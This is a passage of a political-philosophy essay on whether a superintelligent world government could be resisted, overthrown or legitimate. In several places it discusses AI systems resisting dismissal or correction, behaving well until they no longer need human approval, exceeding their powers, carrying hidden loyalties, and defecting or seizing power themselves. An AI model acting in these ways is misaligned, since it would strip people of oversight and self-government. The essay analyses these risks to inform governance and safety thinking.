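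In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant held that the only rational way for states to escape war is to accept common laws, as individuals have done, and form a state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Because he saw that states did not want this, he settled for a league that would prevent wars without ruling its members, though he admitted that it would always be in danger of breaking down.

Kant feared a universal monarchy, in which one power overcame its neighbours and ruled them all. He thought separate states were better, even though they might go to war at any time. He wrote that laws lose force as the area they cover grows, and that a "soulless despotism" that has choked the seeds of good finally sinks into anarchy. He did not explain how this happens, but perhaps distant officials ignore the law, the ruler resorts to fear, and people who have only ever obeyed out of fear have no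 habits of self-government once they are no longer afraid.

Kant's claim about distance is much weaker now than in 1795, when orders travelled at the speed of a horse or a sailing ship. India applies one constitution to more than 1.4 billion people, more than the world's population in Kant's day, and copies of a machine official could apply the same law in every village. His claim about despotism is harder to dismiss. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi had few institutions that did not depend on him, and after rebels overthrew him in 2011 with foreign air support, rival militias fought over the country for years. But Kant was writing about conquest, so his warning applies less directly to a federation that states joined freely.

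Waltz's objection to world government, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), is that a central authority has to be strong enough to protect each member from the others. If the strongest member has an army of a million, the centre needs a larger one, and if two such members might combine, it needs more than two million soldiers. But as the centre grows stronger, each member has more to gain by capturing it and more to fear from a rival capturing it first. Waltz concluded that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". He also noted that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon's defeat took place inside states. Estimates of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion, which began in 1851, run as high as 20 million.

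If a machine ran the world government, the members would compete to control its instructions or the procedure for amending them. If nobody could control either once the machine was running, the members would have less to fight over, but they would also have no peaceful way to change a government they disliked.

### Why people might resist a kind ruler

Some people would want to be rid of a world government even if it were honest, ended hunger, kept taxes low and treated every region alike.

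Nationalists want their own people to make their laws, so better laws made elsewhere do not satisfy them. Manuel Quezon, who campaigned for Philippine independence and became president in 1935, said he would rather see his country run like hell by Filipinos than like heaven by Americans. Kant compared a state to a tree trunk with its own roots, and thought that grafting it onto another state destroyed it as a moral person. But many nationalists accept less than full independence. In 2014 Scots voted by 55 to 45 per cent to stay in the United Kingdom, where they already had their own parliament. A world government that left most powers to its regions might therefore meet less resistance than one that used all its authority.

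Good government might make some religious opposition worse. Some Christians read the Book of Revelation as a prophecy of a world ruler who wins people's trust before the end of the age. To them, a world government that brought peace and prosperity would fit the prophecy better than one that governed badly.

Other people would lose status, because a world government would have little use for generals, ambassadors or heads of state, and machines might do the work of whole professions. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the example of the samurai, whose skill with the sword counted for little against conscripts with modern rifles and artillery. In 1876 the Japanese government banned most of them from wearing swords and ended their stipends. The next year thousands of samurai rebelled in the province of Satsuma, and the conscript army defeated them within months,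 using the same weapons that had led to their loss of status.

Finally, people may not want anyone above them. Kant observed that each state sees its majesty in being under no outside restraint, and he blamed wars partly on this pride, which he thought foolish. But people who share it are not mistaken about what a world government would give them, so a machine could not win them over just by correcting factual errors.

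### Ways to resist

Regional governments are well placed to secede, because they already have offices, tax records and perhaps police. The southern American states that left the Union in 1860 and 1861 took over federal forts and arsenals inside their borders and soon had an army. A region disarmed by a world government could still declare independence but would have trouble defending it.

An armed group with a sufficiently destructive weapon needs no territory and very little support to threaten a world government. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. With a more destructive weapon, such a group might destroy a city, or threaten to until the government gave in, though it could not govern the world itself.

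Mass non-cooperation needs far more people than armed rebellion but no weapons. When right-wing soldiers seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, millions of workers went on strike and many civil servants refused to carry out orders. The new rulers could not run the city and gave up within five days.

People can also resist without organising. The political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s. His *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes how poor villagers deliberately worked slowly, pilfered and pretended not to understand instructions, and how farmers quietly underpaid the official religious tax on rice. The villagers did not expect to overthrow anyone this way, but when enough people behave like this, a law can go largely ignored. Scott also saw how machines weakened the poor. Combine harvesters had taken over much of their paid work,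 and when groups of women threatened to stop planting rice for farmers who hired the machines, they had little success.

Others have resisted by leaving. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argued that for about two thousand years, many people fled to the highlands of Southeast Asia to escape the taxes, forced labour and wars of the valley kingdoms. He thought his account stopped applying after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones let states extend their power into the hills.

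Distance could again make rebellions hard to put down if people settled other star systems. A radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, which would hardly trouble a government, but news from the nearest star beyond the Sun takes more than four years. If a colony there rebelled, and the government sent a fleet at a tenth of the speed of light as soon as it heard, the fleet would arrive about 47 years after the revolt. To avoid this, the government could send loyal machines with the first settlers or forbid anyone to leave.

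### How a revolt spreads

Strikes and uprisings need large numbers, but the first people to join take most of the risk. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join. Suppose 100 people are in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rebel and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rebelling.

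If a single threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first person still throws a stone, but nobody is willing to join a lone rebel. Two people would join if they saw two rebels, but they see only one. The revolt ends with one participant, although this crowd is almost exactly as angry as the other.

The result for any crowd depends on *F*(*r*), the number of people whose threshold is *r* or less. If *r* people are rebelling now, *F*(*r*) will be rebelling at the next step, and the revolt stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original crowd *F*(0) = 1, *F*(1) = 2 and *F*(2) = 3, so the revolt grows until it reaches 100. In the altered crowd *F*(0) = 1 and *F*(1) = 1, so it stops at one.

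Granovetter found similar jumps in crowds whose thresholds were less regular. Suppose the 100 thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 12, only around half a dozen people end up taking part, but if it is 13, nearly everyone does. Even an observer who knew the exact average could not predict which would happen.

A revolt can be less fragile in a larger population. If 200 people include two with each threshold from 0 to 99, raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 makes no difference, because the two people with threshold 0 are enough to bring in everyone whose threshold is 2 or less. But people usually see only part of the population, so a revolt can still die out in one town while it spreads through another.

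In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained that the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone because people had hidden how they felt. Someone who hates a government but fears punishment will praise it in public. The neighbours hear only the praise, and each may conclude that few others are unhappy. When a few people speak out, they make it safer for others, and a government that looked secure can fall within weeks. After the Berlin Wall opened, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had surprised them completely. A quiet decade under a world government would therefore be poor evidence that its subjects were content.

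### How often revolts succeed

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as successful if it had clearly helped to bring about its full aim within about a year of its peak. Chenoweth extended the record to 2019 in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020).

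| Period | Non-violent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth and Stephan thought the main advantage of non-violent campaigns was their size. People who would never pick up a gun may join a strike or a march, and many of them have relatives in the army, the police or the civil service. Soldiers are less willing to fire on such a crowd. Chenoweth also found that campaigns almost always succeeded if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at their peak, which would be 280 million people in a world of 8 billion.

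The recent decline has several possible causes. Average peak participation in non-violent campaigns fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent in the 2010s. Organisers relied more on marches, which they could arrange quickly online, and less on strikes, which do rulers more damage. Governments also became better at dividing movements and tracking their leaders. Because these changes happened together, the decline does not show how much surveillance contributed.

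Rebels against a world government would have no foreign state to give them money or shelter, or to put pressure on the ruler. Secession has also been especially hard. In the original data, about one in ten violent campaigns for secession succeeded, and none of the very few non-violent ones did. The data also leave out revolts that a government stopped before they grew large enough to count, so the success rates probably overstate rebels' chances.

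### Rulers who no longer need their subjects

In 1741 the philosopher David Hume wrote that force is always on the side of the governed, because they outnumber their rulers, so rulers depend on opinion. Hume thought that even a sultan of Egypt who could force his unarmed subjects to obey needed the willing support of his Mamluks, the slave soldiers who kept him in power. A ruler with a robot army might not need even that support.

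Human soldiers have often refused. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take control of the government, but the units they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle to seizing power. They describe three dangers:

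- Leaders could build military and government systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that appear to serve everyone.
- A few people could get sole access to AI that far surpasses what others have in strategy, weapons design or hacking.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mainly discuss how a small group might take power, but the same AI systems would also help a ruler keep it and make repression less risky for him. Kant expected citizens with a say over war to be cautious about it because they would have to fight and pay for it, whereas a monarch who risked nothing could treat war as a "pleasure party". A ruler whose machines did the fighting would risk just as little by making war on his own subjects.

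Workers and taxpayers would lose their hold over rulers too. Carvalho draws on earlier research suggesting that European elites gave up wealth and power to democratic states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories. Elites also had a reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because they needed educated and healthy workers. If AI and robots did the work, both reasons would weaken. The powerful could even use strikes themselves, since whoever supplied most of the world's artificial labour could withdraw it from a country that displeased them. Someone out of favour might find that the AI agents he relied on had become less useful, and be unable to prove that anyone had interfered with them.

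Machines that make revolts less likely to succeed could reduce what a ruler must give his subjects to keep the peace. Suppose a ruler and his subjects are dividing 100 units. A revolt would have a 0.3 probability of success and would give the subjects everything if it succeeded, but they would lose 10 by fighting whether or not they won. They can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from revolting, so a ruler who wants peace has to give them at least 20. If machines cut the probability of success to 0.05, the subjects can expect −5 from revolting, and a selfish ruler can keep the peace while giving them nothing.

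Carvalho presents his scenario as a worst case, not a forecast. A benevolent machine might give its subjects most of the 100 however weak they were. But they would depend entirely on its goodwill, because they could no longer punish it for treating them badly.

People could try to build machines that refuse some orders, as human soldiers and police can. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and inspections that look for hidden loyalties. A world government's founders could build police robots that will not fire on peaceful crowds. But the founders would have to decide in advance which orders the robots may refuse, and if the robots could refuse, a large enough crowd could again overthrow the government.

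### Finding the first rebels

Surveillance could stop a revolt before force became necessary. In Granovetter's crowd, the government would only have to remove the person with threshold 0. If it couldn't identify that person, it could frighten everyone enough to raise each threshold by one, and then nobody would be willing to go first.

A government that read everyone's messages might know how unhappy people were even if their neighbours did not. It could calm them by fixing what they complained about, or keep them from learning how many others agreed with them. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead people to act together, including some that supported the government.

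East Germany's experience suggests that a government can know a lot about its opposition and still fail to suppress it. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and over 170,000 informers, or roughly one person in sixty. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway, and the forces sent to stop them held back because officials were unwilling to start a massacre. Machines could give a government both information about its opponents and forces that would obey orders to suppress them.

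The more people a plot involves, the harder it is to hide. If the government has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each member, independently of the rest, a plot of ten people has about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret. The chance falls to about 37 per cent for 100 people and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. Surveillance would therefore work much better against mass uprisings than against a few people with a very destructive weapon.

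Searching for those few would also catch many innocent people. The earlier example assumed 8,000 potential attackers in a world of 8 billion people. A test that recognised 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for each potential attacker. Arresting them all would make new enemies. A superintelligence could probably watch all 8 million closely instead, which would be less cruel, though many of them would resent that too.

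### Rebels with machines of their own

All this assumes that the government's machines are much better than anyone else's. Carvalho also considers a world where AGI is cheap to develop and run, so that small organisations and even individuals have it on their own computers. Nobody could then coerce them by cutting off access, and every country could have its own system. He thinks this would reduce the danger of concentrated power but not end it, partly because governments might restrict AI to keep rogue states and armed groups from developing advanced weapons. A world government would have the same reason to restrict AI, but would find it much harder if people already had capable systems of their own.

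Rebels might not need machines as powerful as the government's if weapons favour attack. Suppose there are 1,000 cities, and protecting a city takes as many resources as attacking one. The government has to protect every city, but the rebels can choose a single target, so even a government with 999 times the rebels' resources would leave one city exposed. If protecting a city took only a tenth of the resources needed to attack it, the government could protect them all with 100 times the rebels' resources. The outcome would therefore depend partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which nobody knows.

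Hurting a government is also easier than replacing it. A machine that ran on computers in many places would not die in an epidemic, so rebels with an engineered disease could threaten only the people it governed. That threat would work only on a ruler that cared about those people, so a benevolent government would be easier to blackmail. It could refuse to ever bargain with such groups, but then it might lose a city whenever a threat was real. Attacks on data centres and power stations would threaten a machine whether or not it cared about the people it governed.

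### Machines that change sides

Hume's Mamluks also show the danger of depending on armed servants. In 1250 they murdered the sultan and soon ruled Egypt themselves. A reader commenting on LessWrong's page for *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the task and cannot easily use people to control it, which makes it easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. A ruler who relied on AI to stay in power would face the same risk. Replacing human soldiers and officials would remove possible rebels, but also people who could have helped to stop the machines.

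An army of copies could also change sides very quickly. Human armies often lose loyalty one unit at a time, which gives commanders some warning. Copies of one AI system might all have the same threshold for defecting, so if rebels found a message that turned one, it might turn the rest within minutes. A ruler could mix systems from several builders to prevent this, but each added builder makes it more likely that at least one system is disloyal.

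This danger is greatest for human rulers who depend on machines they do not fully understand. A superintelligence that ruled in its own right would have no human master to betray. It would still have to keep its subordinate systems loyal, but it would probably understand them much better than a human ruler could.

### Peace without agreement

Nationalism, religion, lost status and the wish for self-government would probably persist however rich people became, so even a well-run world government should expect some resistance. Whether rebels could win depends on who controls the machines, whether the machines stay loyal, and whether weapons favour attack over defence. If one authority controlled loyal machines far better than anyone else's, a successful revolt would be very unlikely, which is why *AGI and Lock-in* expects a dominant institution to be able to suppress every threat. If capable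 AI were widely available, or the machines were unreliable, the fifth premise would be much weaker.

Even a government that no one could overthrow might not have achieved universal cooperation. The subjects for whom a revolt was worth −5 kept the peace because fighting was hopeless, without agreeing to any division of the 100. Kant called this sort of despotism the churchyard of freedom, because it brings peace by weakening every force. He hoped instead for peace based on a balance between active rivals. The subjects' peace would also last only as long as the machines worked, whereas people who accepted a government's right to rule would have less reason to revolt when the machines failed.

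## Whether its rule would be legitimate

A ruler that nobody can overthrow may still have no right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most political philosophers distinguish de facto authority from legitimate authority. A government has de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it, because many of them believe it has a right to command. It has legitimate authority only if it has that right. A sufficiently persuasive superintelligence could probably convince people that it had this right whether or not it did, so widespread belief wouldn't be enough to establish the argument's sixth premise, that the machine's rule would be legitimate.

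The right to rule also has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a government is justified in making and enforcing rules. In the stronger sense, its commands create duties, so people do wrong if they disobey. A machine might be justified in closing a laboratory that was making a plague even if nobody had a duty to pay its taxes.

### A ruler that helps people do what they should

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities exist to serve the people they command. An authority is legitimate over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following its orders than by using your own judgement.

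Suppose a fisher has good reason to preserve the stock but cannot tell how many fish are left. Working alone, she chooses a safe catch in 60 seasons out of 100. An agency with better data sets a safe quota in 95. If she follows the agency only when she agrees with it, she is still relying on her own judgement and still chooses a safe catch in only 60 seasons. To get the benefit, she has to let the quota replace her own estimate. Raz thought all real authority works this way, and he called orders that replace a person's own judgement pre-emptive reasons.

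A superintelligence could meet this condition on many subjects. It might know better than any government how to prevent a war or an epidemic, and people already have reason to want both prevented. But Raz also required that deciding a matter well be more important than deciding it for yourself. The machine would have no authority over matters that fail this second condition, however much it knew, and most people would include marriage and religion among them.

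On this view, people do not need to understand the machine's reasoning as long as they can judge its record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this the most promising route to legitimate machine rule, but doubts that people could judge the record of a ruler far more capable than they are. The machine would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it could influence the statistics people used to assess it. But citizens would notice a war or a famine more easily than a slow loss of independence, so the service conception gives stronger support to a machine that keeps the peace than to one that remakes society.

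Other critics think Raz's test measures the wrong thing. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, accepts that a real authority's orders are pre-emptive reasons, but argues that the benefit of following someone's orders is the wrong kind of reason to give them authority. You might save more for retirement by doing whatever a gifted accountant tells you, but the accountant would have no right to demand that you obey. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain why they bind people. If that is right, a machine that made better laws than a democratic parliament would still lack part of what makes the parliament's laws binding.

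### Knowing better does not make one the boss

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to force you to stop. Someone who wants to put a superintelligence in charge has to explain why its knowledge entitles it to give orders as well as advice.

A defender could answer that governments solve problems that advice cannot. If every country needs to cut its arsenal at the same time, somebody has to set the timetable, and a timetable that each country may ignore is useless. That is a good reason to have a central authority, but it does not show that the machine should be that authority. An elected assembly could adopt the machine's timetable and keep the authority, as long as its members could still judge when to reject the advice.

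### Reasons that citizens can follow

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and officials can justify its use with reasons accessible to everyone. Rost argues that a superintelligence would fail this requirement, and distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. A superintelligence's reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to inspect it, which better tools might fix, and incomprehensible if people could inspect every step and still not follow it.

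American courts have already faced a milder version of this problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, although its developer kept its workings a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. COMPAS was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if they had seen it, just as a patient reader can work through a 200-page judgment. A superintelligent machine's reasoning might be too complex for people to follow even if it were disclosed.

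Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because a machine that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose much of its advantage. This is disputable, because people can often check an answer they could never have found. A mathematician may spend years on a proof that others verify in a month. Rawls asked for public reasons for a law, not that citizens be able to devise it. A machine might search millions of treaties by methods nobody understands and propose one whose merits any voter could see.

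That reply works only for decisions that people can check. Many others depend on forecasts, such as a decision to ban research that the machine predicts would prove fatal in thirty years. A machine that could find the best law could also find the most convincing argument for a bad one, and people might not be able to tell that the law was bad.

Jürgen Habermas instead required legitimate law to come from discussion among free and equal citizens. A machine that made a decision and then explained it clearly would not meet this requirement. The Habermas Machine fits this ideal better, because people criticise its drafts and vote on them.

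### The kind master

Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, where nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. By the same test, a benevolent superintelligence would dominate its subjects unless they could control it.

This objection holds even if the machine never does anything wrong. When a human institution dominates people, Pettit's followers can propose reforms such as stronger courts or new officials. Rost points out that such reforms would not remove the domination if it came from the gap in ability itself. A court that the machine could outwit or ignore would give the machine's subjects no real control over it.

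Much of the present world also fails Pettit's standard. Citizens of a small state have no control over the nuclear powers that could destroy it. For them, the choice might be between several dangerous masters and one. A single master that prevented the others from attacking could be an improvement, though it would still fall short of freedom as Pettit understands it.

### Guardians who really do know more

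Since Plato, some writers have wanted the wisest to rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship and argued that it demands more knowledge and virtue than any group of people has ever shown. His examples of guardians were all human. A superintelligence would be the first candidate that might have enough knowledge.

Part of Dahl's critique would then fail, because a machine could know more about epidemics, trade and the effects of a law than any electorate. But guardians also need to know which aims to pursue, and MacAskill and Moorhouse gave reasons to doubt that better reasoning would lead people to the same ones. If there is no single correct way to balance liberty against safety, a more intelligent machine could not find one.

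Dahl's requirement that rulers be virtuous becomes, for a machine, the problem of alignment. Before handing over power, people would also have to recognise that the machine was wise and well-meaning, and they might lack the ability to judge. They can test a bridge designer by waiting to see whether the bridge stands, but this kind of test could fail with a guardian of the whole world, because it might behave perfectly until it no longer needed their approval.

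Self-government would also still have value if machines made better decisions. People who make their own laws learn to bargain, take responsibility and live with opponents, and they may value governing themselves even when they make mistakes. Landemore's defence of democracy, however, may not hold in that case. She argues that diverse groups make better decisions than even the ablest individuals, but her argument is about human groups and human individuals.

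### Six tests for a machine in office

Rost gathers these objections, with others from law and AI safety, into six tests. The tests apply to a machine with a limited job, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Nations keep all their other powers, and people can suspend or end the machine's role and must renew it at intervals. Rost also assumes that the machine is at least trying to do its job.

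| Test | What it asks | Human comparison | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Does it meet a defensible standard, such as giving reasons that citizens can follow? | COMPAS | Fails; needs new theory |
| **Accountability** | Can others see what it does, question it and impose penalties? | Central banks | Fails at present; better technology might help |
| **Corrigibility** | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved; better technology might help |
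| **Non-domination** | Can people contest and control what it does? | European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| **Subsidiarity** | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' checks on EU law | Fails; better design might help |
| **Resilience** | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

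Rost calls four of these failures structural because they would remain however engineers built the machine. Better institutions might fix two of them. Independent courts could enforce the limits of the machine's authority, which would help with subsidiarity, and several machines that checked one another would be less fragile than one. The failures of legitimacy and non-domination need new theory, since Rawls and Pettit assumed that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds.

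The tests also stop working as separate checks. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. But if overseers cannot understand a superintelligence, they cannot follow its reasons, judge its answers or contest its decisions, so three checks weaken at once.

One objection to Rost's analysis is that its tests come from democratic and republican theory, so a machine defined as far beyond human understanding may be bound to fail them. Rost replies that human institutions vary on the same tests, with central banks doing fairly well and the sentencing program badly. That shows the tests can distinguish between institutions, but someone who judges governments only by their results could still reject the tests.

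The standard is also very demanding. A proposal that fails any of the six tests is inadequate, although Rost accepts that existing institutions do not fully pass them all. People choosing a government would want to know whether the alternatives were worse. Rost also agrees that engineers might be able to solve the problem of public reason if the machine's reasoning turned out to be opaque but not incomprehensible.

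Rost also considers only one machine. Citizens with capable AI advisers might be able to question it properly. They would have to trust their advisers, but they could compare answers from several advisers built by different groups. Rost also explicitly excludes world government. A machine with final authority over everything would presumably have even more trouble passing the tests on scope and control than the limited official Rost describes.

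### The danger of a permanent tyranny

Caplan, the economist who credited changes of leader with softening communist rule, examined the worst outcome in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that communist rule was most secure at its worst. Stalin and Mao starved millions yet ruled until they died, whereas reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

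Totalitarian rulers could have closed their borders to stop officials from comparing life at home with life abroad. But then they would have stopped learning from other countries and fallen behind rivals who might one day remove them. A world government would not face this dilemma because there would be no countries outside its rule.

Caplan thought that better surveillance would add little to a regime's control, since the Soviet Union had kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He believed the threat to such regimes came from secret sceptics inside the party, and he worried more about brain scans that could expose them and medicine that could keep a dictator alive. A machine ruler with machine officials would not need brain scans or life-extending medicine.

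He then estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

| What Caplan assumes | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
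| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admitted that these figures involve guesswork, and noted that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. He gave numbers so that others could see how serious he thought the risk was and how new evidence should change the estimates.

Caplan's estimates of a 25 per cent risk under a single world state and a 5 per cent risk overall imply that he gave such a state at most a one in five chance of arising. Anyone who thinks AI makes one much more likely should raise the 5 per cent estimate. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically. He doubted that AI could provide another route, because modern communications would stop the first country from keeping a breakthrough to itself for long. That reason would be weaker if an intelligence explosion gave the country a decisive lead within months.

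Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), warned that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to a greater one. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, set out the same trade-off in a LessWrong post. A singleton would make nuclear war less likely, give the world one strategy against pandemics, and make regulating dangerous technology at least conceivable. But a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk, since it could permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

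By Armstrong's modest standard, a singleton would be acceptable if it was at least as good as any developed democracy today. His hopeful first impression from history was that dictatorships often change from within, that the years after a violent transition are the most dangerous, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations. He presented this as a plan for research and treated his conclusions as tentative, partly because there is no good historical example of a large, recent democracy with no outside world.

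His evidence includes the reforms that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. If Caplan is right that foreign prosperity prompted those reforms, we can infer little from them about a world state, especially one whose rulers never die.

If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, and Caplan's estimate of 25 per cent is right, a world government would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. If tyranny is half as bad, a cut of about 12.5 points would be enough. Caplan wondered whether endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would raise the requirement above 25 points. One of Armstrong's readers also questioned the benefits, because wars between states might become civil wars, as Waltz had feared.

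### Whether safeguards could bind such a ruler

Founders could give the machine a narrow job, such as preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction. This would answer some of the objections above, since people could judge its record more easily and would keep control of everything else. Rost describes three ways the job could grow. Parliaments that saw how well the machine worked might vote to give it more to do, and each step could be democratic and well intentioned. In a crisis, the machine might exceed its powers so successfully that everyone approved afterwards. And its original job might have no clear limit, because preventing weapons could mean supervising biology, then universities, then schools.

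Local self-rule would give regions their own powers and some means of defending them. In the European Union, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed law should be left to member states, and if parliaments holding a third of the votes object, the European Commission must reconsider. In 2012 objections from twelve parliaments forced a review for the first time, over a proposed law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of political support, and the rules would have let it go ahead. A machine free to overrule its regions in the same way would be bound only by its own restraint. Regions would be better protected if they ran their own police, power stations and computers, though they could also use these to rebel.

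Forethought would put time limits on its temporary arrangements, so that they lapsed unless people renewed them. It cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, and adds that founders could measure a term by the amount of computing done as well as by the calendar. This matters for fast machines because one that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do the equivalent of 20,000 years of thinking in a 20-year term.

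Rome limited its dictators to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the emergency in sixteen days and resigned. The limit worked while other Romans were strong enough to punish a dictator who stayed on, but they could not match Julius Caesar's army, and he became dictator for life. A machine's builders might do better by designing it to stop when its term ended, but this would require giving it the goal of stopping or making it unable to continue. Even then, a persuasive machine might win every vote to renew its term.

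Revocability, the power to dismiss the ruler at any time, runs into the same difficulty. Rost lists the ways in which a superintelligence might accept dismissal:

- It might value being open to correction, which assumes that alignment has succeeded.
- Its builders might find constraints that hold however clever it is, but nobody has demonstrated any.
- It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the far more capable ruler that the argument needs.
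- It might conclude for itself that accepting correction keeps people's trust and so helps it govern.

People would also have to be able to live without the machine. If it ran the farms, hospitals and power grid, switching it off could kill millions, so the right to do so would be of little use. People could keep that right usable by training human officials and regularly running regions without the machine, though this would be somewhat less efficient.

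People could not leave a world government for another country, so they would lose what seems the simplest protection against a government they dislike. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* makes this one of its main objections, because people harmed by such a government's policies could not "vote with their feet". The lack of exit also makes consent harder to establish. John Locke thought that people who stay in a country tacitly agree to its laws. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea. Hume's objection would apply to everyone under a world government, since they would have nowhere else to live.

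Whole regions would therefore need a right to leave. Even a few independent regions would let everyone else compare their lives with life outside, and Caplan thought such comparisons had done the most to wear down tyrannies. But a government founded to control terrible weapons could hardly let a region leave and build them. It could let regions become independent in everything except weapons inspections, but they would then remain subject to the power people had most reason to fear.

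These rules can constrain an unwilling superintelligence only if someone is strong enough to enforce them. If the machine is willing to follow them, the rules are still useful because it can learn from them what people want, and people can use them to recognize when it has exceeded its powers.

### Many centres of power

Some writers conclude that nobody should build such a ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages and towns that managed shared fisheries, forests and water without a central authority. She and others defended polycentric government, in which many overlapping bodies make decisions. If one body fails, the others can keep working, and people can try different policies and see which work.

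The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* applies a similar idea to AI. It argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because voluntary cooperation combines the knowledge of billions of people, and that AI systems could join as further specialists. As long as each system was small compared with the rest, it would gain more by trading than by attacking, and people would not have to agree on one set of goals for them all. The model is the American constitution, whose framers set institutions against one another because they cared more about avoiding tyranny than about finding the best policy.

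This plan works without solving the problem of how to combine human values, and it avoids the first strikes that a bid for world power might provoke. By Caplan's estimates, it also carries a much lower risk of tyranny, 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall. Pettit's followers should like it too, provided the people in it keep enough power to check the machines.

The Foresight Institute argues that people could still trade with machines that were better at everything, because each side gains by specialising in what it does comparatively well. This holds when each side is protected from the other simply taking what it has. The Institute itself attributes human cruelty to animals to their lack of such protection, and admits that voluntary cooperation could break down if one party grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. An intelligence explosion might make one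 party that large.

Polycentric government also protects poorly against dangers that a single failure can unleash. If 200 states each have a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a deadly release from their laboratories in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 18 per cent. A world government with equally good local inspectors would face the same odds, but it could force the worst states to improve. A reader's comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an EA Forum essay, quotes Bostrom's view that surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of such dangers, and that the case for them is stronger the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is. The Foresight Institute proposes instead that many parties watch one another. That could work for large factories, but each party would have to let rivals into its laboratories.

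### What people say they would accept

There is little direct evidence on whether people would accept rule by a machine, and it is several years old. In 2021 IE University in Madrid published a survey that asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, but 69 per cent of British and 60 per cent of American respondents were against the idea. Younger Europeans liked it more than older ones.

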